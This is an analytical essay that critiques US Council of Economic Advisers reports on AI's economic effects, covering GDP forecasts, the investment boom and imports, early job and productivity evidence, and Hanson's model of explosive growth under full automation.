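In 2016 there was almost no data on what AI had done for growth, so Obama's economists used evidence on industrial robots instead. They cited a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels of 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, in which robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Over ten years, that rate would raise output per hour by about 3.7 percent. Trump's first council cited the same study. The study measured actual effects, but robots are used mostly in factories, and AI could spread much more widely or prove harder to use.

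By 2026 the council could draw on forecasts about AI itself, and it assembled estimates of how much AI would raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Three come from papers by economists, one by Daron Acemoglu, one by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, and one by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues. Another comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group. The rest come from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, Oxford Economics and PwC, companies that sell financial services or advice.

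| Estimate | Increase in GDP | Period | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | US |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 1.5% | 10 years | US |
| Oxford Economics (2024) | 1.8–4% | 8 years | US |
| McKinsey (2023) | 2.4–4.1% | Long run | Global |
| Alonso and colleagues (2022) | 4.7–19.5% | Long run | US |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | 10 years | Global |
| PwC (2025) | 1–15% | 10 years | Global |
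| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20–45% | 10 years | US |

The estimates differ greatly. Acemoglu's amounts to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be hard to notice. Aldasoro's amounts to 1.8 to 3.8 points, enough to double or nearly triple normal American growth. For comparison, the council cited an estimate that the information technology revolution had raised US GDP by about 14 percent.

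Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Aldasoro and colleagues reach their high figures by assuming that AI affects every sector at least somewhat, while the range from Alonso and colleagues depends on whether AI replaces mainly skilled or unskilled workers. The council explained these assumptions but did not assess which were more plausible. It also gave PwC's estimate as 1 to 15 percent in the table but 8 to 15 percent in the text.

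### Whether the investment boom rules out low growth

The council calculated that AI-related investment had raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates". But half a year of growth at that annual rate adds only about 0.65 percent to GDP, which is less than even Acemoglu's estimate of 0.9 percent.

The comparison would be doubtful even with a larger number. The low estimates measure how much more the economy will produce once people use AI in their work. The 1.3 percent is spending on things like data centres, computers and software, and domestic spending of this kind counts towards GDP whether or not the purchases prove useful. The council acknowledged in a footnote that its figure excluded any productivity gains, and presumably expected those gains to be added on top. That is reasonable while companies keep investing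 at the higher level. If they stop, the increase from investment disappears, leaving the output that the data centres make possible, which is what the forecasters were trying to estimate.

Imports reduce the number further. GDP covers only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending, and many of the servers in American data centres come from abroad. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, but only about 0.3 points after. The net contribution in the second quarter was 0.6 points. Over the two quarters, this investment added a little over 0.2 percent to GDP net of imports, about a third of what the council's rate implies. The White House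 attributes the 1.3 percent to the council's calculations, and the size of the figure suggests that the council counted imported equipment in full.

Prominent economists have had a similar disagreement about the boom. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* that Jason Furman, Obama's last council chair, had calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been just 0.1 percent without data centres and information-processing technology. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. His colleague Joseph Briggs thought the AI explanation of growth was so intuitive that it may have discouraged people from looking more closely. Imports probably explain much of the difference between Furman's and Hatzius's estimates. Hatzius and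 Briggs were criticising a popular account of the economy, but their objection also applies to the 1.3 percent figure in the council's paper.

Official statistics may also understate AI's contribution. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that statisticians may record some AI servers as supplies that companies use up, which do not count as investment, and may miss income that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad. When the three economists added up the output of technology industries instead of spending on technology, the contribution was about 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second. Goldman Sachs had earlier estimated that AI had added about 0.1 points a year to measured growth since 2022, but 0.3 points on the bank's own measure of AI companies' activity (Fortune, 2025).

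The boom has also continued. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), measures AI-related spending's contribution to growth after adjusting for trade. On that measure, the spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, even though net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Before subtracting imports, technology investment accounted for half of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 on the broadest definition and 44 percent on a narrower one, according to James Knightley of the bank ING.

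The council's comparison of AI with the early American railways was better supported, though it used different measures for the two. It compared AI's contribution to growth with railway investment as a share of GDP, which peaked at 2.6 percent in 1854. Carpinelli and colleagues put technology investment at about 4 percent of GDP, so the scale is comparable, although their category includes ordinary software and computers that companies would have bought anyway.

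The best argument against the lowest forecasts is the potential revenue from new data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At full use, it would pay for itself in about a year. If customers keep paying these prices, sales of AI services could soon add as much to GDP as the construction has. These sales would be actual output, though those to other businesses count only indirectly, through what those businesses produce.

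### The Pax Silica comparison

The council also looked for a link between AI and growth across countries by comparing the G7 with members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. The partnership's members range from Japan, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, to Qatar, which invests in data centres. The council reported that members' economies had grown at an average rate of 2.5 percent between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1 percent for the G7. It called this "not surprising", given the members' "forward-looking view of AI and technology".

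The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, after the period in question, so the partnership can't have caused the growth. The council's figures also don't establish that countries which take AI seriously grow faster, which may be all the council meant. The United States and Japan belong to both groups, so the difference comes from the other members. Some of these, such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, export a lot of energy and have growing populations, both of which can raise total GDP without AI. A better test would compare each country's growth before and after 2022. The White House repeated its comparison of the two groups almost unchanged in the April chapter.

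### Jobs and productivity since ChatGPT

On employment, the council called the evidence "a mixed picture" and cited three studies from 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations such as programming and customer service. The Yale Budget Lab found no correlation between AI exposure and unemployment. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment fell in sectors where AI can directly replace people, but rose in others that rely on tasks AI can do. The council added that overall unemployment was just 4.4 percent in December 2025.

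Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by another year. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026, and still find no widespread job losses. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent after November 2022, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample.

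Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The study's earlier headline figures of 13 and then 16 percent are not directly comparable, because they were adjusted for changes at each company. On the new measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has since widened by four points. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

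Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces this discrepancy mainly to the education, health care and public administration sectors. Other findings are consistent with a role for AI. The gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists people, much as Johnston and Makridis had found. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

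The unemployment data are more reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined a national survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. They found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford result. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a less exposed job, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. That is much better than joblessness, but it could still mean lower pay or a wasted degree.

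In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper from November 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues agree with the council's reading. Drawing on analysis done mostly in June, they describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change to come later.

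They also find only small effects on productivity. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Soto and colleagues find higher productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but no clear change in the trend there. One explanation is that experiments usually measure single tasks. A programmer who writes code 10 percent faster does not make the company 10 percent more productive if the code then waits for testing or approval. Most companies also still use AI lightly or not at all.

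The council had allowed for this delay. It called total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, a lagging indicator, and noted that some of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. Carollo and colleagues also think large, lasting gains are likely. But a large gain in productivity is the first of the council's three conditions for Jevons' paradox, and it hasn't yet happened across the economy as a whole. The stable employment of the past three years therefore isn't evidence of how customers will respond when AI makes a wide range of services much cheaper.

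## Whether the reports considered transformative or very rapid AI

Most of the evidence in the council's reports concerns AI that takes over only part of people's work. Transformative AI would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It might come about through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all, or on some definitions most, of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Obama's economists speculated about such a future for two pages in 2016. In 2026 Trump's second council only defined AGI and cited a growth rate of 45 percent a year for an economy in which machines can do everything.

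### Two pages on the end of work

Jason Furman and four other officials wrote in the opening letter of the Executive Office of the President's 2016 report that machines were unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, but they expected machines to overtake people at more and more individual tasks. The report also includes a box about the longer run, titled "The End of Work?".

In the box, Obama's economists contrast AI with earlier machines. The wheel, the assembly line and the computer made people stronger or faster but left the thinking to them. AI imitates intelligence, so it might replace most workers instead of making them more productive. The economists saw early signs of this in translation, basic writing and music composition. This is hard to reconcile with the report's main text, where the case for continued employment rests on human creativity and judgement.

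The economists also cited Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's argument that a few winners take most of the gains in digital markets, so the rewards of AI could go to an even smaller group than the highly skilled. And if production needed hardly any labour, wages could no longer distribute what the economy produces, and society would have to find another way to do so. The council did not suggest one, and elsewhere in the report it rejected the best-known candidate, a universal basic income. Its fallback in case of heavy job losses was stronger unemployment insurance and job creation, both of which assume that people can eventually return to work.

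Obama's team called the scenario speculative and gave it no date, probability or numbers, so the box is more a thought experiment than an analysis. But it raised the right question, and the report advised policymakers to prepare for a range of outcomes because the evidence did not allow specific predictions. The report's highest growth forecast, from the consultancy Accenture, was that AI could double annual growth in 12 rich countries by 2035, which is much less extreme than the box's scenario.

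### New ideas and diminishing returns

Trump's first-term Council of Economic Advisers asked in 2019 whether AI was just the next phase of automation or "a real break from the past". It was thinking in particular about whether AI would change how people come up with new ideas. This matters because new ideas are a main source of productivity growth, and an AI that speeds up research could also speed up its own improvement. The council promised to explore both possibilities. Its introduction concluded that AI would change the value of different skills and that overall wages would be higher in the long run, which leaves open whether AI is a break from the past.

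Biden's council paid more attention to what might slow AI down. Its March 2024 chapter stressed diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more resources than the one before, and warned that forecasts of AI's capabilities had often been wrong. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to expect slow progress. Developers can make up for diminishing returns by spending more, and they have done so. By the council's 2026 figures, the computing power used to train a model has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Forecasters have also been too cautious at times, as well as too optimistic. The 2016 report noted that experts had underestimated progress in image recognition, where the best system's error rate on a popular test fell from 26 percent to 3.5 percent in four years.

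### How Hanson gets to 45 percent

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers defined AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google as companies trying to build one or the other. It cited a 2001 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson predicted explosive growth if AI can do all human tasks. For that reason, the council wrote, the implications of AGI deserved further study but were "generally outside the scope" of its analysis. The council repeated this exclusion almost word for word in the April chapter.

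The council gave Hanson's figure of 45 percent annual growth without explaining where it comes from. A shortage of workers normally limits growth. A company can build more factories, but if the population grows by only 1.5 percent a year, each new factory has fewer people to run it and adds less output. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson removes this limit by assuming that machines can replace any worker. Investors can then add labour by building more machines, which get cheaper as fast as computers do.

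In the simplest version of the model, each input has a weight, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one percent. Steady growth is then:

*Growth = (general technology growth + labour's weight × population growth + computers' weight × rate of computer price decline) ÷ (1 − capital's weight − computers' weight)*

Hanson gives labour a weight of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year. While people do the work, growth is (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3 percent. Once machines can do every job, labour's weight moves to computers, and growth becomes (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ 0.23, or 45 percent. The numerator grows fivefold because much more of the economy improves at the speed of computers, and the denominator halves because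 the economy can reinvest its output in almost everything it needs, including labour.

Hanson also considers a world in which customers insist on human beings for some services, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05. Growth is still about 31 percent, but the outcome for workers is completely different:

| Who does the work | Growth a year | Output doubles in | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with some computers | 4.3% | 16 years | Rise |
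| Machines, except for some human services | about 31% | 27 months | Rise |
| Machines only | 45% | 18 months | Fall as fast as computer prices |

In the last case, wages could drop below what a person needs to live on. People could still become much richer if they owned a steady share of the machines and other capital. Obama's economists raised the same problem in their box. In the April chapter, the White House cites Hanson's growth rate but leaves out the falling wages, although the chapter has a section on AI and labour.

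The 45 percent figure is an illustration and is sensitive to the assumptions. Raising the weights by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. But Hanson also assumes that new machines are ready instantly and never wear out, which makes growth faster than it could be in practice. Hanson also cited an earlier projection from historical trends, whose median estimate was that the world economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025. That hasn't happened, which is evidence against the projection but much less against the model, because the model describes what follows if machines can replace workers and does not depend on a date.

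The council defines AGI as AI that performs all intellectual tasks, but Hanson's machines do physical work too. If AGI arrived before capable robots, people would still have to do the building, nursing and repairs, and growth would probably be slower than in his model.

### A growth rate among the levels

In January the council listed Hanson in its table of GDP forecasts as "≥45%", directly below a study that predicts a gain of 20 to 45 percent in ten years. The two look similar, but every other number in the table says how much larger the economy will be at the end of a period, whereas Hanson's is a rate of growth. An economy that is 45 percent larger after ten years has grown by an extra 3.8 percent a year. An economy that grows by 45 percent every year doubles in 22 months and is 41 times as large after ten years. (Hanson's own rate compounds continuously, which makes the increase about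 90-fold.)

A note under the table mentioned the difference. In April the council replaced the number with "See note", which is better. But the text of the April chapter still says that AI could raise GDP by between 1 percent and "more than 45 percent", a range that makes sense only if one treats the growth rate as a level.

### Does the exclusion fit the rest of the paper?

The 2026 paper leaves out AGI, the kind of AI most likely to transform the economy. Its comparison with the Industrial Revolution is still meaningful, since less general AI might also have that effect. But five of the eight forecasts that remain in its table lie entirely below the 14 percent that the council credits to the information technology revolution, which is not usually considered a second Great Divergence.

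The council reports that the length of task an AI system can complete has doubled every seven months for six years, and that the price of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year. It concludes that the AI of the future "will likely be very different" from today's. Most of its forecasts look eight or ten years ahead, and a seven-month doubling time would mean 17 doublings in ten years. The trend may well stop before then, and the council points out that such regularities are not laws of nature. But an analysis limited to specialised AI in effect assumes that the trend will stop.

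The council also argued that new technologies have ultimately led to more employment and higher pay, but that AI could be an exception if it became able to work as independently as people do. Task length is a measure of progress towards that independence, but the council discussed it in a different part of the paper and didn't connect it to the exception.

The council wrote that AI agents could not carry out substantive projects by themselves or fully replace even a remote executive assistant. It cited a March 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. On the council's own trend, the length of tasks AI could complete had more than tripled between that study and the April chapter. By October the statement was clearly out of date. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin 2026) described economics papers that AI had written entirely by itself from short prompts by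 Furman. The papers would not earn a young economist tenure, but Irwin found them remarkably competent. Furman had also used Anthropic's Claude in his spare time to build a website of economic data and analysis, which would once have taken thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget.

Hanson's more detailed models suggest that it is hard to say where "narrow" AI ends. In these models, computers get cheaper and take over one type of job after another, with no particular day on which machine intelligence is invented. Under one set of assumptions, the share of job types done by computers rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

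### Scenarios instead of forecasts

The council said it focused narrowly on data it could measure because AI's future is uncertain. Even AI's present effects are hard to determine. In EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), the economist Jed Kolko gave measurement problems as the first reason, starting with the ambiguity of AI exposure.

Experts also disagree about what comes next. The Carnegie Endowment describes three camps. The "alarmed" camp expects investment and self-improving AI to keep producing leaps in usefulness. The "patient" camp thinks the current technology has basic limits and companies will adopt it slowly. The "excited" camp expects the gains to create many new jobs.

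Furman (2024), in *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past*, argued for caution, observing that work had changed surprisingly little in 15 years of predictions about it. The exception was the shift to working from home, which most discussions before 2020 had ignored. This is a good argument against relying on one forecast, but a weaker argument for leaving possibilities out, because the one large change had been mostly overlooked.

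But advice is most useful when things are changing fastest, since Congress can take years to alter taxes and benefits. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that not knowing how fast AI will displace workers is no excuse for failing to help them now. The council also had plenty of theory to draw on. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models, including ones in which AI automates tasks, creates new tasks or takes over research. It was revised in September 2025, four months before the council's paper came out.

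*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds most arguments about explosive growth unlikely to be decisive, and considers such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. It also warns against high confidence, because regulation or physical bottlenecks could hinder that growth. This is roughly the right level of belief for a government economist, who should take the possibility seriously but leave it out of a table of forecasts because it is too uncertain.

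Scenarios let officials work out what would follow from each such case without claiming to know which will happen. In a May 2025 speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr returned to two scenarios he had set out earlier. In the first, companies adopt AI gradually and use it mainly to assist people, which still raises productivity a good deal. Barr thought it necessary to consider more sweeping changes as well.

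The council could have built two scenarios from Hanson's paper alone. In one, customers still want human services and wages rise with the economy. In the other, machines do everything and people's incomes depend on what they own. The scenarios call for different policies, which politicians are already debating. Sperling (2026) notes in *On AI* the growing support for an "AI dividend", which would give every American an equal stake in the technology. Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under Clinton and Obama, wants the goal to be full employment instead. That is the better goal in the first scenario, but in the second it would leave people working for almost nothing unless they also had a dividend. The council had good reason to keep Hanson's number out of its forecasts, but it could have spent a page on what his model implies about wages and ownership.

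### Furman's case for replacing the council's staff

In October 2026 Furman, now a professor at Harvard, told Irwin that if he were running the council today and had to choose between 20 staff members and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. He considered AI with fact-checking agents more reliable on facts than any human. He also partly answered the question about new ideas that Trump's first council had raised in 2019. He said AI was still less creative than the best people and better at routine analysis, but that what counts as routine keeps changing with each new model.

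After much criticism, Furman went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), where he estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. He thought that AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of the job he had held there as a junior economist under Clinton. The other 5 percent was looking after the chair, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips.

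Furman argued that seniority and talent do not protect people from AI. A CEA chair spends most of the day briefing the president, testifying and making speeches, while junior staff and even some senior economists mostly analyse and write at a computer. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, who have similar backgrounds but run meetings and build coalitions, are probably safer than senior economists at the CEA. He doubted that measures of AI exposure would capture such differences. His argument directly challenges the 2024 index, which treated difficult work as protection.

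Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, collected the first replies. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under Biden, said that its work is tailored to very busy people who want to know how a jobs report fits the president's agenda and today's trip to Iowa. He said that reading the room is a human skill that AI will probably never master. Predictions of what AI will never do have often been wrong, but Furman agrees that people must do the meetings, and he and Bernstein differ mainly over how much of the job meetings make up.

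Claudia Sahm, who worked for Furman at the council, asked where senior economists would come from if nobody hired junior ones. His former staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury and to found the Yale Budget Lab. Furman's career supports her objection, since by his reasoning the council would no longer offer the job where he trained.

Sahm later argued more broadly in a Bloomberg column that the council's most important task is to stop bad ideas. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered the column in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, when he was on the council's staff in the 1960s. Sahm thinks that AI models tend not to produce such objections. Economists on loan from universities do, because they risk less by saying no than political appointees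 do. A model may produce objections when prompted, but a White House can more easily ignore them because the model has no post to return to and no reputation to lose. The council faces this risk because its AI reports have followed each president's priorities.

Casey Mulligan, who served at the council in Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the health department, saw the opposite of what Furman predicts. After he built AI tools at two federal offices, they could do research better and faster, so demand for it grew and they needed more economists. This is an example of Jevons' paradox and better evidence for it than anything in the council's own paper, though it is one person's account of two offices. The same may not happen at the CEA, because its main customer is the president, who would not have more time to read analysis just because it took less work to produce.
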